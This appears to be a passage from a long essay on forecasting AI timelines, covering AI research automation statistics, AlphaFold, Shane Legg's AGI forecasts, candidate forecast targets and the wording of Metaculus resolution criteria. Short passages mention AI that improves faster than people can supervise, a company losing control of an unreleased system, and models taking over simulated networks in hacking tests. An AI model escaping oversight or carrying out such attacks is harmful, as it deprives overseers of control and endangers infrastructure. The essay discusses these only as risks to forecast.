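A system that automated AI research could have a lower total score than GPT-5, a chatbot released in 2025 that scored 57. Their scores on individual abilities would differ, since GPT-5 fell short on reasoning and retrieval. Counting graph reading as necessary for research could add ten points to the system's total, which would still be far from a pass.

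But meeting these minimums would not be enough, since few well-educated adults could improve a leading AI model. None of the ten headings covers programming or the ability to tell a promising research idea from a dull one.

### How far AI research has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, but more than 90 percent was at the level of collaboration or above.

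*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, so a model was grading work by the same model. The index weights tasks by the working time people spend on them, which may understate the importance of a brief decision that determines what everybody does for the next month.

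OpenAI measures something different, namely how often its agents complete a task that a researcher gives them, without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Research task | Period | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Would take a person two to four hours | October 2026 | 46% |
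| Would take a person four to eight hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation. Even so, the gap between 79 and 25 percent shows that an agent can be good at one part of a research operation and still be a poor substitute for a person at another.

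The weak parts matter because, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a failure in any phase of AI research can hold up the whole loop. OpenAI lists the phases as deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The use of agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning still accounted for a tiny share of the text they produced. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

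AI may next begin to contribute research ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff complained of agents' poor research judgement and attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. They later said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about how to train GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months after GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude matched a researcher's judgement about the next step at difficult points in real research sessions 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

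This activity seems to have made AI improve faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful. If the estimate is right, AI with obvious gaps has already nearly doubled the pace of progress in one industry.

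The figures also give sceptics some support. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the longest task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Naam's estimate from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam acknowledges possible objections, such as that some of the tasks researchers set may be impossible. But the gap is large enough that forecasters shouldn't assume benchmark results carry over to a laboratory's daily work.

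### A narrow tool that changed a science

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists use the shape to work out what a protein does and which drugs might act on it. Determining a single shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and researchers had determined about 200,000 over roughly half a century. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

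AlphaFold can't read a sentence or add two numbers, so it would score about zero on the ability battery. It probably still counts as narrowly transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, since it changed structural biology and the field is unlikely to go back to working without it. It falls far short of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, because medicine and the economy look much as they did before.

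Finding a protein's shape is one step in making a drug. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, and finding the shape of its target takes one of them. A perfect predictor of protein shapes would shorten the process to eleven years. Companies would still need to find a molecule that works, test it for safety and see whether patients recover.

AlphaFold's effects may grow, as those of electricity did, and other narrow tools could shorten other steps. If separate tools removed nine of the twelve years, drugs would arrive four times as fast. This would be Drexler's route, and none of the tools would need general intelligence. But the remaining three years would probably be clinical trials, which would limit the speed of the whole industry.

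### The case for generality

Todd gives the simplest reason to think that generality matters. He argues that AI with narrower abilities than people is a tool that makes its users more productive, as electricity, computers and the internet did while economic growth stayed steady at about 2 percent. AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like additional workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies could build chips.

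*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives examples of bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing. They include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods, making decisions and advancing science. If AI took over only science, designs for new power stations would accumulate faster than people could build them, and each further design would be worth less. Lasting growth therefore requires all kinds of bottleneck work to expand.

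The same reasoning applies inside an AI lab. The Next Web reports that once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. By the bottleneck formula, handing 26 percent of the work to AI can speed up research by a factor of at most 1.35, even if AI does its share instantly.

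Some of the hardest tasks to automate may be the ones most central to research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents have done well mainly on narrow tasks with an easy check for success, such as making a program run faster. Much AI research has no such check. A researcher might spend months on a new training method before anyone could tell whether it was a good idea.

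Memory could be a more basic obstacle. A research project lasts months, and a good researcher remembers which approaches failed and why, and whose results were unreliable. Early in 2026, Todd thought that models could not learn from experience beyond about a week's worth of text. OpenAI's figures are consistent with a memory problem. Agents succeeded less often at longer tasks, and in the six months to August 2026, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A system that needs correcting during tasks of that length may be far from running a year-long project alone.

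These are serious arguments, but they do not establish that transformation needs a passing score. Restrepo assumes that AGI exists and works out what follows, so the model doesn't show that partial automation must fall short of transformation. Growth also depends on how much people produce in the tasks left to them, and new technology can raise that. In the model, population growth limits technological progress until AI takes over all the bottleneck research tasks, and after that progress depends on the growth of computing power. Restrepo's figures have the world's computing capacity rising a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year, while population grows at around 1 percent. If AI took over research completely, the effect could therefore be enormous, even if people still did other work such as driving lorries.

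The memory problem might also be solved outside the model. AI research leaves unusually good records, because the code, data and results of every experiment are already files that an agent can search. Astra handled unfamiliar games partly by keeping compact notes. But notes preserve only what a system identifies as worth recording, and nobody knows how well they would support a year of open-ended work.

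Todd also gives a reason why both sides could be partly right. AI that automates AI R&D could arrive before AI that can do most other jobs, and it could "unlock fully general AI soon after". Todd put the chance of such automation before 2029 at about 25 percent. If that happened, the economy might change only once AI had become general, as Restrepo's reasoning suggests, but the system that set off the change would have failed the test. Forecasters who waited for a system to pass would have little time left to prepare.

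### Observations that would decide the matter

Evidence may come late. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance and that existing benchmarks are not enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. Some observations would still favour one side over the other.

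Todd suggests counting AI as having taken over research when a laboratory's progress would slow more if it stopped using AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers. OpenAI asked 101 people a version of this question, and the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the leading agents. So the researchers judged the agents to be very valuable, but less valuable than the people. An answer near 100 percent would be a strong sign that AI had taken over research despite gaps in its abilities. A laboratory could get better evidence than a survey by withholding its newest agents from randomly chosen teams for a month.

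Comparing automation with the speed of progress would be even more informative. If the share of work that Claude leads rose from 26 to 80 percent and progress stayed at about twice the historical rate, human bottlenecks would be the obvious explanation. If the pace rose fivefold or more while the systems still performed poorly on memory or vision, the argument that research needs generality would look weak. Forecasters would also have to allow for limits on computing power, which experiments need. Researchers disagree widely about how much this matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work closer to forty times as fast.

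Averages could hide the steps with the lowest success rates, so it would help to track those steps separately. Success rates on writing code to serve models, choosing research directions and running projects that last weeks would be much more useful for resolving the dispute than a further rise in the rate for monitoring, which is already 79 percent. Good results on month-long projects from a system that still scored zero for memory storage would be strong evidence against the view that memory blocks the loop.

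METR (2026) proposes another measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents at improving something. Its example is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If agents are more cost-effective only at small budgets, they are finding the easy improvements and people are still needed for the rest. People would no longer be the bottleneck for that kind of work if the horizon rose above any budget a laboratory could afford.

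None of these observations would show whether faster AI research changes anything outside the laboratories. To find that out, a forecaster would have to watch industries where people still do most of the essential work, such as construction and power generation. The clearest evidence that transformation doesn't need general AI would be rapid growth in these industries' output per worker, driven by inventions from AI systems that could not do the building themselves.

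## Choosing the target of a timeline forecast

The target of a timeline forecast is the event whose date it estimates. It makes more sense to choose a target by starting with the decision a reader has to make. Forecasters often choose "AGI" instead because everyone uses the word, and leave readers to work out what the date means for them. Sarma and colleagues think governments have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability is a poor guide to action. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would raise or lower it.

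Which event to forecast depends on the decision the forecast will inform. A government that wants hospitals and power grids to withstand AI-assisted attacks needs to know when such attacks will become possible. A labour ministry planning to retrain workers needs to know when employers will want fewer of them, and in which jobs. A foundation that funds AI safety research may want to know when AI could do much of that research itself, because a five-year doctoral programme is a poor investment if AI could do so in three years.

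The government also needs enough notice. Suppose hospitals take 18 months to strengthen their defences, and a dangerous ability reaches downloadable models six months after the first closed model has it, which is roughly the gap the AI Security Institute found for hacking. If the government waits for that first model, hospitals will finish a year late. It has to act on a forecast, or on a sign that appears at least a year before the first closed model has the ability.

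### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg's forecast is a good test of how useful a date for AGI is to any of these people. He co-authored the universal measure and co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Few people have forecast AGI for so long, and his date has hardly changed.

In the December blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for a decade he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI" for 2025. He thought computing power would no longer be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. His probability distribution for the date had 2025 as the most likely year and a mean of 2028, and he was 90 percent confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He did not define "roughly human level" or forecast a score on the intelligence measure he and Hutter had published two years earlier. He also predicted that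 sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did, which is likely to happen with any undefined target.

The mean of a distribution is not usually the date with a 50 percent chance. In 2011 Legg left the forecast unchanged and described it as log-normal, a lopsided shape in which a few very late dates pull the mean upwards. For this shape, counting in years from the forecast,

median = (mode × mean²)^(1/3)

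Legg's log-normal distribution had a mode 14 years away and a mean 17 years away, so its median was about 16 years away, in 2027. In answers to a questionnaire the same year, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10, 50 and 90 percent dates for human-level AI. The medians differ by only about a year, but the log-normal distribution would put the 90 percent date at about 2036, about 14 years earlier than his questionnaire answer.

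In the October 2023 podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked how anyone could measure progress towards AGI, and Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can. He gave a 50 percent chance that such a machine would exist by 2028. He also explained why he had moved away from the universal measure. Its result depends on which computer runs the environments, and somebody has to choose that computer. He thought it most natural to favour environments like ours, so he ended up using human intelligence as the reference point.

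Two years later he split the target into "minimal AGI" and "full AGI". In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he applied the 50 percent chance by 2028 to minimal AGI, which can do what people can typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

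Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. The system first takes thousands of tests for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team, which may look inside the system, spends a month or more searching for a mental task that people can typically do but the system can't. The result depends on how long the team searches. If the team had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a failure each week, the system would pass a four-week search about 41 percent of the time (0.8^4) and an eight-week search about 17 percent of the time. Two forecasters who agreed on everything except the length of the search could therefore give different dates.

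Legg kept his forecast date of 2028 but became more modest about what would follow. In 2023 he said that human-level machines would be economically transformative, but in 2025 he said that minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionise the world, because the typical person isn't an Einstein.

The labour ministry would learn little from either date. Legg expects that within a few years a company that needed 100 software engineers might need 20, while plumbers' jobs will be safe for much longer, because robots are not ready and will at first cost more than people. The change in software could come before minimal AGI, since a company can use a programming system that is poor at visual reasoning, one of the weaknesses Legg listed in 2025.

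His target suits the security official even less, because it excludes any system with a weakness, even one that has the single ability an attacker needs. A system that could design a pathogen but could not tell which of two cars in a picture was bigger would fail the test. Legg recognises the problem, and says that nobody should put AI on a single scale and that people who don't know a system's strengths and weaknesses will misjudge its risks and uses.

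### Five candidate targets

The table compares an intelligence score with four other targets. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence up to December 2026.

| Target | Warning time | Clarity | Resistance to gaming | Link to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence score | Uncertain, since models took over a small network months before any passed ARC-AGI-3 | Good for a named version of a test, poor for "AGI" | Weak, because companies can train on similar questions | Indirect for both growth and danger |
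| Length of tasks completed | Perhaps a year or more for software work | Good until the test runs out of long tasks | Moderate | Fairly close for software, weaker elsewhere |
| AI R&D automation | Possibly the longest, because faster research would bring other abilities forward | Poor, because each company measures it differently | Weak, because companies hold the data | Close for the pace of AI progress, indirect for the rest |
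| Dangerous-capability threshold | Short | Fairly good for hacking, poorer for biology | Moderate if outsiders run the tests | Close for one kind of harm, absent for growth |
| Growth or employment | None for safety, some for labour policy | Good, despite errors and revisions | Strong | The outcome itself, for labour policy |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks, and scores on a new benchmark aren't comparable with scores on the old one. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that measuring tasks in hours of human work let researchers draw one trend line through six years of progress. It also objects that many readers took the trend as confirmation that AGI was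 near.

Forecasting a date for AGI from the trend requires a further assumption. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put AGI in 2028 by assuming that each doubling of the horizon would take a tenth less time than the one before. The doubling times would then add up to ten times the first, so the horizon would become infinite on a definite date. The commenter argued that an AI able to do ten-year tasks reliably would hardly need four more doublings to do 160-year ones. That seems right, but it doesn't establish when the doublings would start to speed up.

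The test is also starting to run out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. A forecast of when AI will complete month-long projects is still clear and more useful than most, but the forecaster needs another way to check it.

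Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that should make planners reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far off: an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They consider AI R&D automation the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in ability, and it is almost exactly the event that matters to the foundation in the example.

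It is also the hardest of the five to pin down. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. Whether Anthropic is halfway to Sarma and colleagues' second sign or well past it depends on what "substantially" means. Outsiders can't easily check. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that the most important AI research happens inside companies that are hard to see into, and that realistic tests need a great deal of computing power. Sarma and colleagues add that no company wants to be the first to publish such figures if its competitors keep theirs private, so they suggest that companies agree on common measures.

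For the security official, the best target is a dangerous-capability threshold in the relevant domain, with AI R&D automation as an earlier sign. The labour ministry would do better with tests of paid work and employment figures for particular occupations. To choose the occupations, it can use Legg's rule of thumb that the jobs most exposed to advanced AI are those a person can do entirely over the internet with an ordinary laptop. Some decisions don't need a target. For example, Sarma and colleagues think that investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines.

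### Growth figures and the point of no return

Growth and employment are hard to fake, and they measure what a labour ministry cares about, but they may change too late to be useful for safety. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters concerned with AI risk should care about a "point of no return", after which people can no longer do much to prevent a disaster. This point could come years before or after world output accelerates, or any time in between. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably come before, and that most of the risk lies in those cases.

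He was answering people who reasoned that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding visibly to output. That inference is weak. Suppose AI produces 0.01 percent of world output this year and its share grows tenfold each year. It would add about 0.09 percentage points to growth next year, 0.9 in the second year and 9 in the third. World growth often changes by a percentage point from year to year for other reasons, so economists might not be sure of AI's effect until the third year, when its share of output would already have grown a thousandfold.

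Measurement errors can hide the early stages too. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they omit value created by companies such as Nvidia that design chips for other firms to manufacture. In the first year of the example, an error of that size would be more than three times AI's whole contribution.

Law can lengthen the delay between powerful AI and economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers the possibility that governments will stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, which could leave the world with very powerful AI tools that make few people richer. A company might also lose control of a system it had never sold, and this would not affect economic output until the consequences did.

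A serious weakness of Kokotajlo's point of no return as a forecasting target is that people might recognise it only long afterwards, if ever. A forecaster could not check a prediction about it, and a government could not use it as a signal. It is more useful as a reason to watch other things. If the danger is a cyberattack, a government can watch how well AI does on hacking tests. If the danger is AI that improves faster than anyone can supervise it, the share of research that AI does is more relevant than world output. Growth is still worth watching because, in some of the cases Kokotajlo allows for, it would rise before the point of no return, leaving time to act.

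### The case for intelligence theory

Kokotajlo's argument supports forecasting what AI will be able to do rather than its effects on the economy. A supporter of intelligence theory could go further and say that the ability we should forecast is intelligence itself.

Regulators and cautious employers can delay AI's effect on economic growth, but not a model's intelligence score. Researchers can measure a model's ability to learn as soon as it exists, even if no hospital may legally use it for ten years. Task time horizons and performance in simulated cyberattacks share this advantage over growth, so it supports forecasting capabilities without favouring intelligence over more specific abilities.

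A score might also rise before anyone has turned the underlying ability into products or weapons. That could still prove true for the economy, but in hacking, the pass on ARC-AGI-3 came about five months after the first takeover of a small network. A warning is also harder to act on without knowing how soon the event will follow, and nobody knows whether a perfect learning score comes two years before economic transformation or thirty.

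Intelligence theory is also better suited to systems unlike today's. GDPval and the time-horizon tests are designed for an AI that reads instructions and produces documents or code. A system trained entirely on physical simulations, and that used no language, might fail all of them despite being extremely capable. Legg and Hutter's measure would apply to it unchanged, and ARC-AGI-3 would need only a suitable interface. The ability battery is less adaptable because it awards points for reading and essay writing.

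But tests of dangerous capabilities can be just as independent of a system's design. Researchers can check if an attack shuts down a simulated power station, whether a language model or a very different system carried it out. Turning the theory into a usable test also requires human choices, as Legg found when he had to choose a computer. The theory's advantage is small for a forecast that will be settled in the next few years, mostly by language models, but it could be considerable for researchers planning tests for the 2040s.

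The best argument for forecasting learning ability is that a system that could pick up any skill quickly would not need its developer to train it for each job or each kind of attack, so the other abilities might follow from this one. Legg gave a similar answer in 2011, when the questionnaire asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He thought we would be getting close once a machine could learn to play a wide range of games from what it perceives, and carry its understanding from one game to another. If Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 meets that milestone, the five years end in 2031, though the ARC games share one format and perhaps demand less transfer than he had in mind.

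Learning after release also makes the rival targets less reliable. Epoch AI notes that if AI can improve at a task through repeated attempts, pre-release tests no longer set an upper limit on what it can do. A model might fail a hacking test in March and pass it in June without any new training, because it had kept notes on its failures. Anyone who relies on a dangerous-capability threshold therefore has reason to ask how fast the system learns.

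However, the existing score measures a different kind of learning. In the 2023 interview, Legg said that language models already learned immediately from the text in front of them and very slowly from training on trillions of words. They lacked the kind of learning in between, which people use to remember what someone told them the day before. In 2025 he still counted continual learning among the main weaknesses, and gave the example of a new employee, who need not know everything on the first day but has to improve over time.

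ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out one unfamiliar game, not whether it gets better at its job over a month. Epoch AI has tried to get closer to measuring that kind of improvement with EBR-bench, in which a model plays the same long strategy board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, models played reasonably well from the start but gained little or nothing from repetition. A score that measured improvement over weeks of real work would be a much better target than any of the three intelligence scores, and using it would answer the supporter's argument on its own terms. Even then, a fast learner would need equipment, money and access to do something like grow a virus.

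### Dropping AGI, or replacing it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would not use AGI as a forecasting target. Their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone" argues that a company's announcement of AGI, by whatever definition, gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose arrival was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. The effects of general AI would depend on years of further work by the firms that adopt it, and historians might date its arrival only in retrospect, as they do with the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that people who fear AGI confuse a system's capabilities with its power, which depends on what its owners allow it to control.

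Events in 2026 largely support their view of the label. OpenAI tightened its internal security because of a hacking assessment. Its president announced the "AGI era" a month later, but that label did not lead to action. Aguilera Briones includes a position of this kind in the comparison of definitions, as the one that gives no yes-or-no verdict on whether a system is AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when applied to every threshold. A hospital's security staff, for example, had good reason to treat Astra's takeover of the AI Security Institute's hardest network as a milestone. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that no sudden change lies ahead also depends on AI spreading slowly, an assumption that fits the economy much better than a laboratory where AI speeds up its own development.

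Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They think a good definition must be consistent and describe something achievable and measurable. By these standards, they reject all three intelligence measures as definitions of AGI. They consider Legg and Hutter's measure unachievable because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. They reject the other two because those measures treat human abilities as general.

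Proponents of measuring speed of adaptation argue that definitions based on learning have an obvious metric, whereas definitions based on doing require an endless list of benchmarks. This measure suits forecasters better in some ways, because a machine scientist that can't hear could score very well, as could a specialised system that quickly masters one industry after another.

But speed can mean several things. Suppose one system takes a week and $5 million of computing to surpass lawyers at reviewing contracts, and another takes three months and $50,000. The first adapts faster, but more law firms could afford the second. People who fear a sudden attack might care more about the first. "Anything important" also covers no fixed list of tasks, since new ones keep appearing. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition for requiring an evaluator to test against such a growing set.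 They could reply that a sample of tasks is enough to estimate speed, but a forecaster would still have to decide what counts as exceeding people and how much computing the system may use.

### Targets in current use

The largest surveys of AI researchers define their forecast targets by the work machines can do. In the most recent survey that Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A survey a year earlier gave medians of 2060 and 2164. Changing how the question was asked moved the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stayed the same. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, instead asks about systems that meet specified criteria.

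Research groups and companies use different thresholds for AGI. METR reserves the term for AI that can do almost all non-physical work as well as an expert, even projects that last months, which is far more demanding than Legg's minimal AGI. A 2023 Google DeepMind framework, co-written by Legg, has five levels, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people, to "Superhuman", which beats every skilled person. The 10 percent world growth figure comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

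Aguilera Briones argues that anyone who adopts such a definition should ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it and who can change it. Whoever sets the definition decides when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect a company's value, regulation and contracts.

According to a December 2024 news report cited by METR, Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI for their own purposes as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check this financial target, and no company can reach it by training on a benchmark. It would still be a poor guide to intelligence or danger, because a company might earn the money from advertising, and competition might leave the makers of a transformative system with little profit. The milestone would also come too late to help anyone planning safety measures.

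The definition mattered because OpenAI's declaration of AGI would have affected Microsoft's rights under their partnership. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. The announcement did not define AGI, so the date of a verified declaration would have depended on how the panel's members understood the term.

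## Wording the forecast question and converting between targets

The panel in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have had to judge whether AGI had been reached without a written definition. Forecasters try to avoid this problem by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the forecast event has happened. These can be hard to write even for an intelligence score that a tester publishes, because one model can both pass and fail the same test in the same month.

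### What the criteria have to settle

The answer to "Will an AI system score at least 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026?" depends on the harness, which the question doesn't specify. That month, ARC Prize published scores for Astra of 62.7 percent in its Standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own memory features. A spending limit of $10,000 would have made the answer no in both harnesses, because every run cost at least $17,000.

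ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. A forecast question has to either allow or exclude such runs.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, worded its questions on ARC Prize's 2025 contest well. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* counted only the ARC-AGI-2 results, excluded the score of any disqualified entry and allowed for a postponed deadline. A companion question, *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, broke ties in favor of the entry with the lower cost per task.

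Published scores can change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. The review first gave the year's best result on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, as 66.3 percent, and later corrected it to 72.6. A question with a threshold of 70 percent would have resolved as no on the first figure and yes on the second. For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, the final figure came from one model's results on five of the seven. Epoch AI thinks stronger models might have done better if anyone had tested them. So the criteria should also state when the score is read, whose figure counts, and whether an incomplete run qualifies.

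A test's questions may also change before the deadline, or the test may disappear. LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, keeps adding new ones. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached that score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. A later model could score lower on newer problems without being any worse, so a forecast question about this test has to specify which quarter's problems count.

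The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of persuasion risk from medium to high. Forecasters gave this a 40 percent chance, but OpenAI then dropped the category, so the question had no answer. Metaculus also closed *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) without an answer, marking it "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The prize was for chatbots that could pass a Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

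Cancelling a question wastes people's forecasts, but counting a retired test as a no rewards anyone who guessed that the testers would give up, which has nothing to do with AI. It is better to choose a substitute in advance. A workable version of the ARC-AGI-3 question might read:

> Will any AI system score at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games before 1 January 2028? The score must appear on ARC Prize's own leaderboard on that date, come from the Standard harness, and cost no more than $5,000 for the whole run. The scoring rule of December 2026 applies. If ARC Prize stops testing new models before then, the question resolves according to its last published leaderboard.

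Each added condition narrows the question. If a system scored 95 percent for $6,000, the question would resolve as no, although anyone interested only in learning ability would call that a success. The spending limit belongs in the question only if the reader cares about cost.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Forecasters often quote two Metaculus questions from 2020 as "the" forecast for AGI. Anthony (2020) posed the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves much of the wording of the harder one. Both require a single unified software system to meet four criteria.

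| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects |
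| Problem-solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1970s Ferrari racing car from written instructions |

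A typical college graduate could do the easier tasks without trouble, while the harder ones need only be possible for some people. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the ability battery, also helped create the exam questions and the programming test. But the battery adds its abilities together, whereas Metaculus requires all four criteria, so the forecast date is when the last one is met.

For the easier question, the median forecast on Metaculus in the second half of 2026 was 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For the harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the median was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 that October. In early December 2026, the forecast was 15 April 2030, about the same as in February 2025, despite 22 months of progress that included Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. The question's model car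 requirement may be part of the reason, since a high score on puzzle games is little evidence that a robot could assemble one.

People already disagree about whether AI has met the easier criteria. In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met three of the four, leaving only the Atari game. Metaculus still had the question open months later. A system that can work out dozens of unfamiliar games could probably learn this one, but someone has to run the test under the stated conditions, and there's little money in doing so. The question could stay open for a long time, and that would be little evidence of what AI can do.

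The harder question leaves more to judgement. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration can replace the model car. This protects the question from being decided on a technicality, but forecasters then have to predict the administrators' decisions as well as AI progress.

On Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance at 76 percent that the system that resolves the harder question will not deserve to be called AGI. This is only a hint of dissatisfaction, because very little was at stake and the market's creator alone will decide the answer. Longterm Wiki says a system could meet all four criteria and still not be able to act independently enough to replace workers.

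Two published dates may not be comparable even if the forecast questions have identical criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's criteria exactly, but it has shown an expected date in 2036, about six years later than the Metaculus median. Some of the difference arises because Manifold reports a mean, while Metaculus reports a median.

### From a score to an outcome

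To convert a forecast about a score into a forecast about an outcome, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the outcome is if a system gets the score and how likely it is if none does.

P(outcome) = P(outcome given score) × P(score) + P(outcome given no score) × P(no score)

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some system gets the score by the end of 2030. The chance of the outcome by then, which might be a large cyberattack, is 20 percent if a system gets the score and 5 percent if none does. Then

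P(outcome) = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.10 + 0.025 = 12.5 percent

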